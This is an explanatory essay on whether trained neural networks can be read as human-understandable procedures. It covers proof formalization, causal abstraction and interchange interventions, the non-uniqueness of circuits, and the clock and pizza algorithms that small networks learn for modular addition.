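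Relying on other people's results this way takes trust, a subject of *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026), a history of the project. In October 2026, Axiom replaced much of that trust with a computer check. Over 24 days, its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for that theorem, which they avoided by taking a different route. None of the departures overturned the classification.

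The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, so it is even harder to read from start to finish. But it consists of 2.05 million declarations, mostly definitions and proved statements, averaging 21 lines each. A mathematician can open any of them, see which others it uses, and let the computer check the rest. Programmers work on large programs such as operating systems in much the same way. They call a function by name and rely on a description of what it does, without reading its code.

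People usually count as understanding something if they know its overall plan, can examine any part they need to, and have good reason to trust the rest. If they had to hold all of it in one mind, hardly anyone would understand the classification, and nobody would understand a modern operating system. By the usual standard, the argument from size fails for proofs and programs, because its first premise is true of them and its third is false.

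The largest networks, though, would take far more reading than the original proof, which is about 6 million words at 400 words a page. The estimate for a trillion weights is 600 billion words, or 100,000 times as much. Even if a network that large divided neatly into parts, people would need machines to do most of the reading.

### Whether trained networks have such parts

People wrote the classification so that other people could follow it, while training only lowers the loss. This difference may show in how many other parts each part depends on. Han Yangmei's report for China Science Daily, *AI writes nearly a million lines of code* (2026), describes another project that is turning part of the classification into computer-checked proofs. For one theorem, the project's network of results had 30,298 statements and 186,187 dependencies, which is about six per statement and only about 0.04%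 of the possible pairs. A neuron in Kimi K3 that takes input from the model's full width depends on 7,168 numbers. The comparison is rough, because many of those inputs may barely matter and a neuron may be the wrong unit to count.

A model's parts can also mislead when it has few connections. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Linear models seem to qualify, because each weight shows how strongly one input counts towards the result. But he points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who looked only at that weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

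Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and compare AI models to the weather, in which countless weak interactions produce patterns that nobody could find by following single molecules. They recommend studying large-scale patterns of activity instead. They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers in that study spent months identifying a group of neurons involved in one task, but the neurons explained the model's behaviour less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

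But the comparison with physics may overstate how much large-scale descriptions can capture. Lillicrap and Kording note that temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are all the same and retain little of their past. Brain cells may each be different and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Neurons in a trained network similarly differ according to what they have learned. If that detail matters, a few large-scale quantities won't capture it.

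The right parts may also exist but differ from the ones in the architecture. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that a network's layers may not match the steps of its computation, since several layers can sometimes do the work of one, or one the work of several. They propose rewriting the network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. In their example, a model identifies both the species and the colour of an animal. The original layout mixes the two tasks, but the rewritten version separates them, and each then has a short explanation.

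Gauderis and colleagues also require these explanations to contain enough detail to rebuild each part they cover, to within a chosen error ε. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any part of a network but uninformative. The best explanation is the shortest one that meets this standard. Researchers can therefore test the third premise on a given network by looking for a set of parts with short explanations and checking whether the rebuilt parts, put back together, behave like the original.

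Networks also differ from checked proofs, which have no errors and so stay reliable however many steps they have. In a network, a small error in one part feeds into the next and may grow. If it grew by 10% in each of 100 layers, it would end up almost 14,000 times larger. Errors can also shrink or cancel out, so this doesn't rule out the approach, but a good explanation of every part might still not add up to a good explanation of the network.

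### Whether something other than large matrices would be easier to read

Another possible response to the argument is to build AI from logic or models of cause and effect, which seem far easier to read than giant tables of weights. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* rejects the idea that such methods are inherently more interpretable. A textbook diagram might show that the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, that either can wet the pavement, and that wet pavement is slippery, but that diagram has only five items. Lipton's point about large decision trees applies to large diagrams too.

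The case for matrices is that a network's complexity may come from its subject matter. A system that can predict text on every topic has to represent a great deal of the world, whatever its design. If so, another design would have to hold the same complexity. Changing the form can even add to it. Any ReLU network can be converted into an equivalent decision tree, but a tree that covers every on-and-off combination of just 100 neurons could have up to 2^100 branches.

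Matrices also have practical advantages over the brain, the other known route to general intelligence. Researchers can copy a digital network, stop it at any point, run it again on the same input and read every weight exactly. Brain cells fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection is difficult.

There are good replies to the argument from size. Much of what makes networks hard to read seems to come from how they store information rather than from the subject matter. Superposition, if it occurs, mixes unrelated features only to save space. A design with separate parts for knowledge, planning and goals might be easier to follow, even if the knowledge part were still huge.

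We can also imagine programmers writing a chatbot by hand, with a chess engine, an algebra program and a very long list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. Someone who changed Antarctica to Canada in that entry could expect penguins to turn up in the chatbot's poems about Canada. The list would be far too long to read, but the programmers would know what each entry was for and which parts of the program used it. Nobody has built such a program that matches a modern language model, so it may not be possible. But the example shows that two systems could contain the same amount of knowledge and still differ greatly in how easily people could read them. The amount of knowledge explains why both would be large, but not why a trained network should also be tangled.

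### Storing learned knowledge as text

If the form of the weights is part of the problem, a system might learn sentences instead. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of Paul Christiano's proposal for doing this. In Barnes's example, people want to classify photographs of dogs but don't know all the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, while some in the new photographs are on grass. A network could learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky", which works on the labelled photographs but fails on the new ones.

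In the proposed method, a program searches for a text of instructions, z, that people find plausible and that also helps them label the photographs correctly. It looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

P(z) is how likely people think it is that the instructions are true before they see any labels. P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone who believes the instructions would give photograph x its correct label y, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. The search would need far more of these judgements than people could make, so other models learn to imitate the human answers.

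Suppose that "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both. If people find the description of the dog a thousand times more plausible, it scores higher by log2(1000), about 10 bits. People then use the higher-scoring text to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns from their labels.

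The text would fit on a page if it covered only a few breeds of dog, but if it covered everything a large model has learned, it could again be too long to read, because putting knowledge into sentences doesn't reduce the amount of it. Some knowledge also takes up more space in words, so the text could well end up longer than the file of weights it was meant to replace. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to explain how to go through each image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are before they could describe ears or fur. People can at least add pictures to instructions about dogs, but it is much less clear how they would explain what a model has learned about protein folding.

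Barnes hopes that AI systems could help people use a text of that length. In debate, for example, two models argue about the answer to a question and quote the passages that support their side, so the person judging them reads only those passages. This is another form of local access, and it depends on the models bringing up whatever matters. A model might also have to store the text and produce passages on request, which would put most of the knowledge back in a network's weights.

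Barnes's other suggestion is to keep the network and learn notes about its parts along with the weights. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears. People could then use the ear detector without reading how it works, so the text could be much shorter. But a note could be wrong, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the labelled photographs. To guard against this, Barnes would have people judge whether the notes fit the structure of the network. If they saw the snow detector activate the husky detector with no contribution from ears, tail or fur, they could reject the notes as implausible. She leaves open what kind of notes would let people do this for a large network.

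## When a network can be said to follow a procedure

Every network follows a procedure in the sense that it carries out its own arithmetic. That arithmetic is of the same kind whether the network translates French or plays Go, so it doesn't explain how the network does either. A reader wants steps about the task, such as "work out by how much a exceeds b", because a person can judge whether those steps are sensible.

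Correct outputs don't show that a network follows a particular procedure, because two networks can find the larger of two numbers by different steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation and a network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires their intermediate values to match. Comparing intermediate values requires a map from the network's activations to the quantities in the procedure, but if any map is allowed, almost any procedure will match the network.

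### A rock that runs every program

Philosophers ran into this problem while arguing about whether minds are computer programs. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that consists of a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument with a rock and seven minutes of its existence:

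1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can number its states from 1 to 7, one for each minute.
2. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.
3. Let A mean "in state 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B mean "in state 2, 4 or 6".
4. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

The same trick works for any other automaton of this kind. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him could count as running the WordStar word processor.

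Chalmers replies that the map covers only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes, while an automaton's rule also covers states that did not occur. If the rule is that D follows C, a system implements it only if it *would* have gone to D had it been in C. The steps that did occur must also be reliable, so that A would still have led to B if the weather had been slightly different. Putnam's argument does not ensure that either condition is met.

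In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers with the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. That may matter for theories of consciousness, but it helps little when reading weights, because the reader wants to know what the network would do with other inputs.

Chalmers also found that his own requirement is easier to meet than it looks. One device might output 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first device also keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, the record is enough to work out which state the prime tester would be in. There is therefore a map under which the first device implements the second, even for inputs it never received. Yet the first device has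 never tested a number for primality, because all of that computation is in the map.

Chalmers's solution is to require a separate part of the physical system for each value in the procedure's state. The parts must interact as the rule requires for every combination of values. A fake could then succeed only if every part kept a record of every other part. With three parts, the fake would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that requiring one part per value may be too strict, since ordinary computers move values around in memory. It is too strict for trained networks, which often spread a value over neurons that also carry other values.

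### Causal abstraction on a network that adds three numbers

Researchers who study networks have an advantage over philosophers with rocks, because they can put a network into almost any state they like. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this into a test. Their example is a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9, which a person might do by adding the first two and then the third. We can give it two hidden neurons, one that computes x + y and one that passes on z, and an output neuron that adds them. The test goes like this:

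1. Write down the suspected procedure, with a name for each intermediate value: S = x + y, then output S + z.
2. Choose a map, here from S to neuron 1 and from z to neuron 2.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), which gives 15.
4. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the value of neuron 1, which is 3, with its value from the other run, which is 9.
5. Make the same change in the procedure, which gives 9 + 3 = 12, and check that the network also outputs 12.

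Geiger and colleagues call step 4 an interchange intervention. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs, and the same is true for z, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to changes in the same way.

One successful swap proves little, because a different procedure can predict the same output. In one rival procedure, neuron 1 holds y + z and the network then adds x. This predicts 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the rival procedure predicts 15, but the network still outputs 12. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and a computer can check them all for a network this small. For larger networks, researchers usually test a sample and report the share of swaps in which the output matches the procedure's prediction, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

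Trained networks are seldom so tidy. Consider a second network with these hidden neurons:

u = x + y + 2z  
v = 2x + 2y + z

Its output is (u + v)/3, which equals x + y + z. Neither neuron alone holds the partial sum, and swapping either one between the first two inputs gives 10 or 11 instead of 12. But (2v − u)/3 equals x + y, and (2u − v)/3 equals z. If we convert u and v into these two quantities, swap the first, and convert back, the neurons become 15 and 21 and the output is 12. The partial sum is held in a mixture of the two neurons. The conversion is a linear map, which only mixes activations in fixed proportions.

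*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a trained network with the same property. The network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the objects in a pair are either the same or different. Two diamonds and two smiling faces count as alike because the objects match within each pair. The natural procedure is to compare the objects in each pair, then compare the results. Researchers could not match the values this procedure computes to groups of neurons, but a rotation of the activations, a simple kind of linear map, was enough to reveal them.

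A third adding network shows a limit of the test. Its three hidden neurons pass on x, y and z, and the output neuron adds them. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 together gives the result that "add x and y first" predicts, and swapping neurons 2 and 3 together gives the result that "add y and z first" predicts. Both procedures pass every such swap, although the network adds nothing before the output neuron. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) deals with this by treating "nothing added yet" as a separate hypothesis. For GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, it compares five possibilities at each layer: nothing added, one of the three pairs added, or everything added.

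### How free maps weaken the test

The linear map above has only four coefficients and did little of the computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task counts as implementing *every* procedure for that task that would fit in the network. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer's activations are different for every input, and that every possible output is reachable from each layer.

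These assumptions allow the equivalent of Chalmers's device with a record. If the activations differ for every input, they record the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can compute any intermediate value from them. After a swap, the map can give activations that lead to whatever output the procedure predicts.

Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps, because a proof that they exist does not show that anyone can find them. They used the task with two pairs of objects and a network with hidden layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seems to mark where the network stops keeping the two comparisons separate. With a map that was itself a ten-layer network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where that happens. Complicated maps even reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

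The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is Juana. The suspected procedure first works out the order in which the names appear. The Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task, and the 410-million-parameter model begins to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet with non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size matched the procedure on 100% of swaps.

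These maps did badly on test sentences containing names absent from their training data, apparently because they had memorised facts about particular names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether a map works on new material. They also suggest using only linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores its values linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They offer no general rule for how much complexity is too much.

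Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements a procedure in a minimal sense even when the map between them is very complicated, because someone could still use the map to control the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. If a child compares two pairs by the general procedure, we can expect the child to manage with arrows as well as faces. A map fitted to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this unless it also works for arrows.

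Using only linear maps does not entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a value that behaved this way, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one using only two dimensions of the activations.

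The researchers then deleted those two dimensions, and the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, so it hardly needed this "carry" to add. The map had apparently joined two unrelated directions in the activations, one along which sums with and without a carry differ, and another that raises or lowers the answer by ten. The researchers could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. In another model, the same kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, which is not a rule of English. Deletion is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, but it is an easy check that the swaps alone do not provide.

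### Thousands of explanations for eighteen weights

More than one explanation may meet even strict criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and so 18 weights, few enough for a computer to search the possible explanations thoroughly. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

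Researchers commonly explain a network in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is removed, and then work out what each of its neurons does. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logical operations in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. The second is to start from a procedure and look for neurons that pass the swap test. They tried only two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

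Wider networks had more competing explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than about four operations didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

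Many of these explanations are weaker than they sound, because a circuit that gives the right answers on its own may not be what the full network relies on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron alone gives the right answers, and preferring the smallest circuit does not help choose between them because they are the same size. But if we set A to 0 while the input is 1, the full network still outputs 1, whereas a network with only A would output 0. This rules out the explanation that includes only A, and the same change to B rules out the one that includes only B. The explanation that includes both neurons is consistent with both results.

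This doesn't rule out the 159 matches, since those had passed the swap test. But XOR has only four different inputs apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few ways to fail. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if they only want to predict and control a network. For those who want a single explanation, they recommend testing it in several ways and requiring it to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough.

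Language models have the same problem to some degree. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because a large network has so many possible circuits that some are bound to add up to nearly the same result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

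### Five conditions

These results suggest what a reader should require before treating a network's weights as a reasonable procedure:

1. **A simple map, fixed in advance.** The reader decides what kind of map to allow before seeing the results. If a program has to fit the map, it does so on one set of inputs, and the test uses others.
2. **Faithfulness under intervention.** Changing a value in the network has the effect that the procedure predicts. Deleting the parts that supposedly hold a value does damage, and deleting parts that the procedure leaves out does not.
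3. **A stated range of inputs and error rate.** "It adds whole numbers from 0 to 9 without error" is a claim that someone can check. "It adds" is not.
4. **A description much shorter than the weights.** The length of the map counts too, since otherwise the reader could hide the whole computation in it.
5. **Steps that a person would endorse.** Someone competent at the task would accept each step as a sound way of doing that part of it.

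The first four conditions concern whether the network follows a procedure that a person could read, and the fifth concerns whether that procedure is any good. A network that recognises huskies by the snow around them could meet the first four conditions for a stated set of photographs and still clearly fail the fifth.

The third condition requires an error rate because hardly any description of a trained network is exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". The acceptable error rate depends on what the reader wants the description for.

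The fourth condition matters little for very small networks. Three steps in English are not much shorter than a list of the nine weights in a network that finds the larger of two numbers. For a network with a billion weights, though, the condition prevents a copy of the weights from counting as a procedure.

### A lookup table

We can build a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 without doing any addition on the numbers themselves. It has 200 inputs, one for each possible first number and one for each possible second number, and 10,000 hidden neurons, one for each pair. The neuron for 27 and 64 has a weight of 1 from each of those two inputs and a bias of −1, so it gives 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Its weight to the output is 91, the sum of 27 and 64.

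The procedure "find the neuron for this pair and read off its answer" meets the first three conditions. It also meets the fifth, because people often look things up in tables. It meets the fourth here because one sentence can describe all 10,000 answers, since each is the sum of its pair. If the answers were telephone numbers, the description would have to list them all, and the procedure would fail the fourth condition.

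This network does not carry the 1. If we replace the values of all the neurons for sums that need a carry with their values from 18 + 11, the output for 27 + 64 becomes 0, not the 81 that written addition gives without the carry. A linear map can still make the network appear to carry. Every answer in the table equals ten times the sum of the tens digits, plus the last digit of the ones' sum, plus ten times the carry. For 27 + 64, that is 80 + 1 + 10. The map can list these three values for each of the 10,000 neurons and treat them as separate quantities. Swapping only the carry then changes the output from 91 to 81, which matches written addition.

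So a table can pass a linear swap test for a method it doesn't use. The first condition excludes this case, because a map fitted to half of the pairs would have no information about the neurons for the other half. The fourth also excludes it, because the map contains a list of 10,000 carries that somebody had to work out beforehand.

### Two methods at once

Suppose that a network adds three numbers in two ways, as (x + y) + z and as x + (y + z), and averages the results. Its four hidden neurons hold x + y, z, x and y + z, and its output is half their total. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the neurons hold 3, 3, 1 and 5, so the output is 6.

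Someone who has found only the first two neurons might say that the network adds x and y, then adds z. That procedure gives the right answer for every input. But if we swap in the value of x + y from (4, 5, 6), the network outputs (9 + 3 + 1 + 5)/2 = 9, whereas the procedure predicts 12. The procedure "add them in both orders and take the average" correctly predicts 9. It meets all five conditions about as well as is possible for such a small network, and a person might accept it as a way of checking a sum.

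The result depends on choosing the map in advance. A linear map that adds 6 to the third neuron whenever it adds 6 to the first would give 12, and so hide the second method.

A network that uses several methods can still be said to follow a procedure. Chalmers points out that one computer can run many programs at once, and that each description of what it is doing can be true. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), networks sometimes run several imperfect copies of a method side by side, and researchers have found parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that write the same answer. A description that covers all the methods can meet the conditions if there are only a few. The description is harder to keep short when a network combines dozens of partial rules, as some language models seem to do in arithmetic.

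### A correct method that no person would choose

The larger of two numbers a and b is also half of (a + b + |a − b|). Few people would find it that way, but it is easy to see why it works. Half of a + b is the midpoint between the numbers, and half of |a − b| is the distance from the midpoint to either of them, so their sum is the larger number. For 5 and 3, that is 4 + 1 = 5. A network that did this would meet the fifth condition, because a person only has to see why each step is sound, not to have thought of it. Small trained networks that use sines and cosines to do modular addition, the kind used on clock faces, may also meet it.

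The network that finds the largest of six numbers with a formula of 39 absolute values is harder to judge. The map is simple, and the formula is exact for all inputs and a little shorter than the list of weights. But even after checking the whole formula, a reader has no reason to call any single step sensible, so the network fails the fifth condition.

That verdict depends on both the reader and the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation relies on concepts its reader already has, and that the field assumes, without proof, that people can understand the methods networks learn. If a mathematician found a reason for each of the 39 terms, the same weights would meet the condition.

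## Small trained networks whose weights were read as an algorithm

Modular addition, written a + b mod p, gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Modular addition is a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, and researchers have described in four steps what small networks trained on it do. Nobody designed these networks to be readable, so they show that ordinary training can produce a procedure. They also show that experts can easily read the same kind of network in different ways.

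### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign as input, then scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. An embedding matrix turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then combine the lists, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and two more matrices turn the neurons' activations into scores. The network has about 227,000 weights, which would take 63 hours to read at one a second.

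The procedure that they found treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/p. The steps are:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of the angles for a and b.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
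3. For each possible answer c, combine the results with the cosine and sine of the angle for c, which gives the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so adding the angles also takes the remainder after division by p. If p is prime, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, and then c is the right answer.

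For p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, seven numbers are spaced evenly around the circle, so each unit is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 102.9, the position of 2. This is the correct answer, because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The network computes only with cosines and sines, but the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

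The scores for all seven answers, at each of three frequencies, are:

| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than 1 and 3. The other frequencies order the numbers differently around the circle, so 1 and 3 are no longer next to 2, and the gap in the total score grows to 3.5.

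With p = 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998, so a little noise could erase the difference. The trained network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a good gap between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of p. The networks they trained followed this pattern as p increased.

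### Which steps the weights revealed

Nanda and colleagues could read the beginning and end of the procedure from the weights alone. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the embedding matrix. Only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and the rest of the network used five of them. They also multiplied the two matrices that turn activations into scores. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the product with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

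Step 2 was harder to read from the weights because it requires multiplying cosines and sines, and nothing in the weights of a layer of rectifiers looks like multiplication. To find the products, the researchers ran the network on all 12,769 possible pairs, recorded the activations, and combined them in the ten ways that the output matrices do. The results closely matched the cosine or sine of the summed angle, with 93% to 98% of the variation explained. This showed what the neurons compute together but didn't explain how their weights produce that result.

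Interventions supported the reading. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Formulas that each used the sines and cosines of a single frequency closely fitted 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten combinations from the activations made the network perform worse than random guessing.

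This result does well on the five conditions for following a procedure. The map uses only sines and cosines, the interventions turned out as expected, and the tests covered every possible input. The four-step description is far shorter than a list of the 227,000 weights, and anyone who knows the two identities can check that each step is sound.

### Memorising before calculating

The network learned this procedure gradually. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. In the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it mostly memorised their answers and did badly on the test pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, the five frequencies grew steadily stronger, but errors on the test pairs hardly changed. Then the memorised answers faded, and accuracy on the test pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

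Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, seems to drive the change from memorising the answers to calculating them. Calculating the answers takes smaller weights than memorising them. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never reached the general method on this task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes an explanation in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. According to the review, this explanation correctly predicted further effects, including networks that lose the general method again.

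After 1,400 training passes, the same network had 227,000 weights but little or no trigonometry in them. Whether it became readable therefore depended on how long the researchers trained it and on a penalty that favoured the shorter method, not on its size.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on the same task can also learn other methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network described above, and seemed to add angles, which they called the clock method. The other had constant attention, so it always weighted both numbers equally. It seemed to work with points inside the circle, which they called the pizza method.

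The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 5 and 4 on the circle of seven, the midpoint is at 231.4 degrees, half their sum of 462.9. Doubling that angle gives the position of 2, as before. Rectifiers can approximate the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two rectifiers can compute an absolute value.

Its weakness is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network that has only the midpoint can't tell these pairs apart. The method's score for an answer is

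|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is the clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite. For 5 and 4 on the circle of seven, the factor is 0.90. For 5 and 1, it is 0.22, so the right answer scores 0.22 and its nearest rivals 0.14.

Extra frequencies help here too, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and all of them right with six. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

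The researchers also used the dependence on a − b to tell the methods apart. After they isolated one circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left most of these methods unexplained.

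Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons of a pizza network double the angle. Let θ be the angle for a + b and γ the angle for c. Adding up the following product over every value of φ in a full turn gives

∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 + φ)] cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(θ − γ),

which is the required score apart from a constant. A network has only a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral as students do in calculus, by adding the areas of rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, at its own value of φ.

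Each neuron's incoming weights form a wave with a certain shift, and its outgoing weights form another. If this explanation is right, the second shift should be twice the first. Yip and colleagues found that it was, almost exactly, in the network they studied most closely, where the values of φ were also spread fairly evenly around the circle. They found the same behaviour in 150 other networks. The scores still looked more like the clock formula than they should, which they traced to weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These waves make up for the pizza method's failures on opposite pairs.

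A reader learns very little from one neuron's value of φ, because it is only one of many points at which the network samples a curve. A whole group of neurons together performs the step that makes sense as reasoning, which is doubling an angle.

### Later doubts about the two methods

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether the clock and the pizza are separate methods. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and, for the neurons of each frequency, examined the totals that the neurons compute before applying the rectifier. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, so the clock network contained the pizza pattern too. Its neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which had been thought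 to identify a pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of newly trained networks of each kind and found them nearly indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A different kind of network that receives the two numbers' embeddings side by side formed a torus. The disc is a flattened version of that torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as variants of one design.

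This seems to leave most of the original reading intact, since the five frequencies, the form of the output scores and the interventions don't depend on how the network multiplies. Step 2 does change. The neurons receive a wave in a plus a wave in b, and their rectifiers, not attention, appear to produce the sum of the angles.

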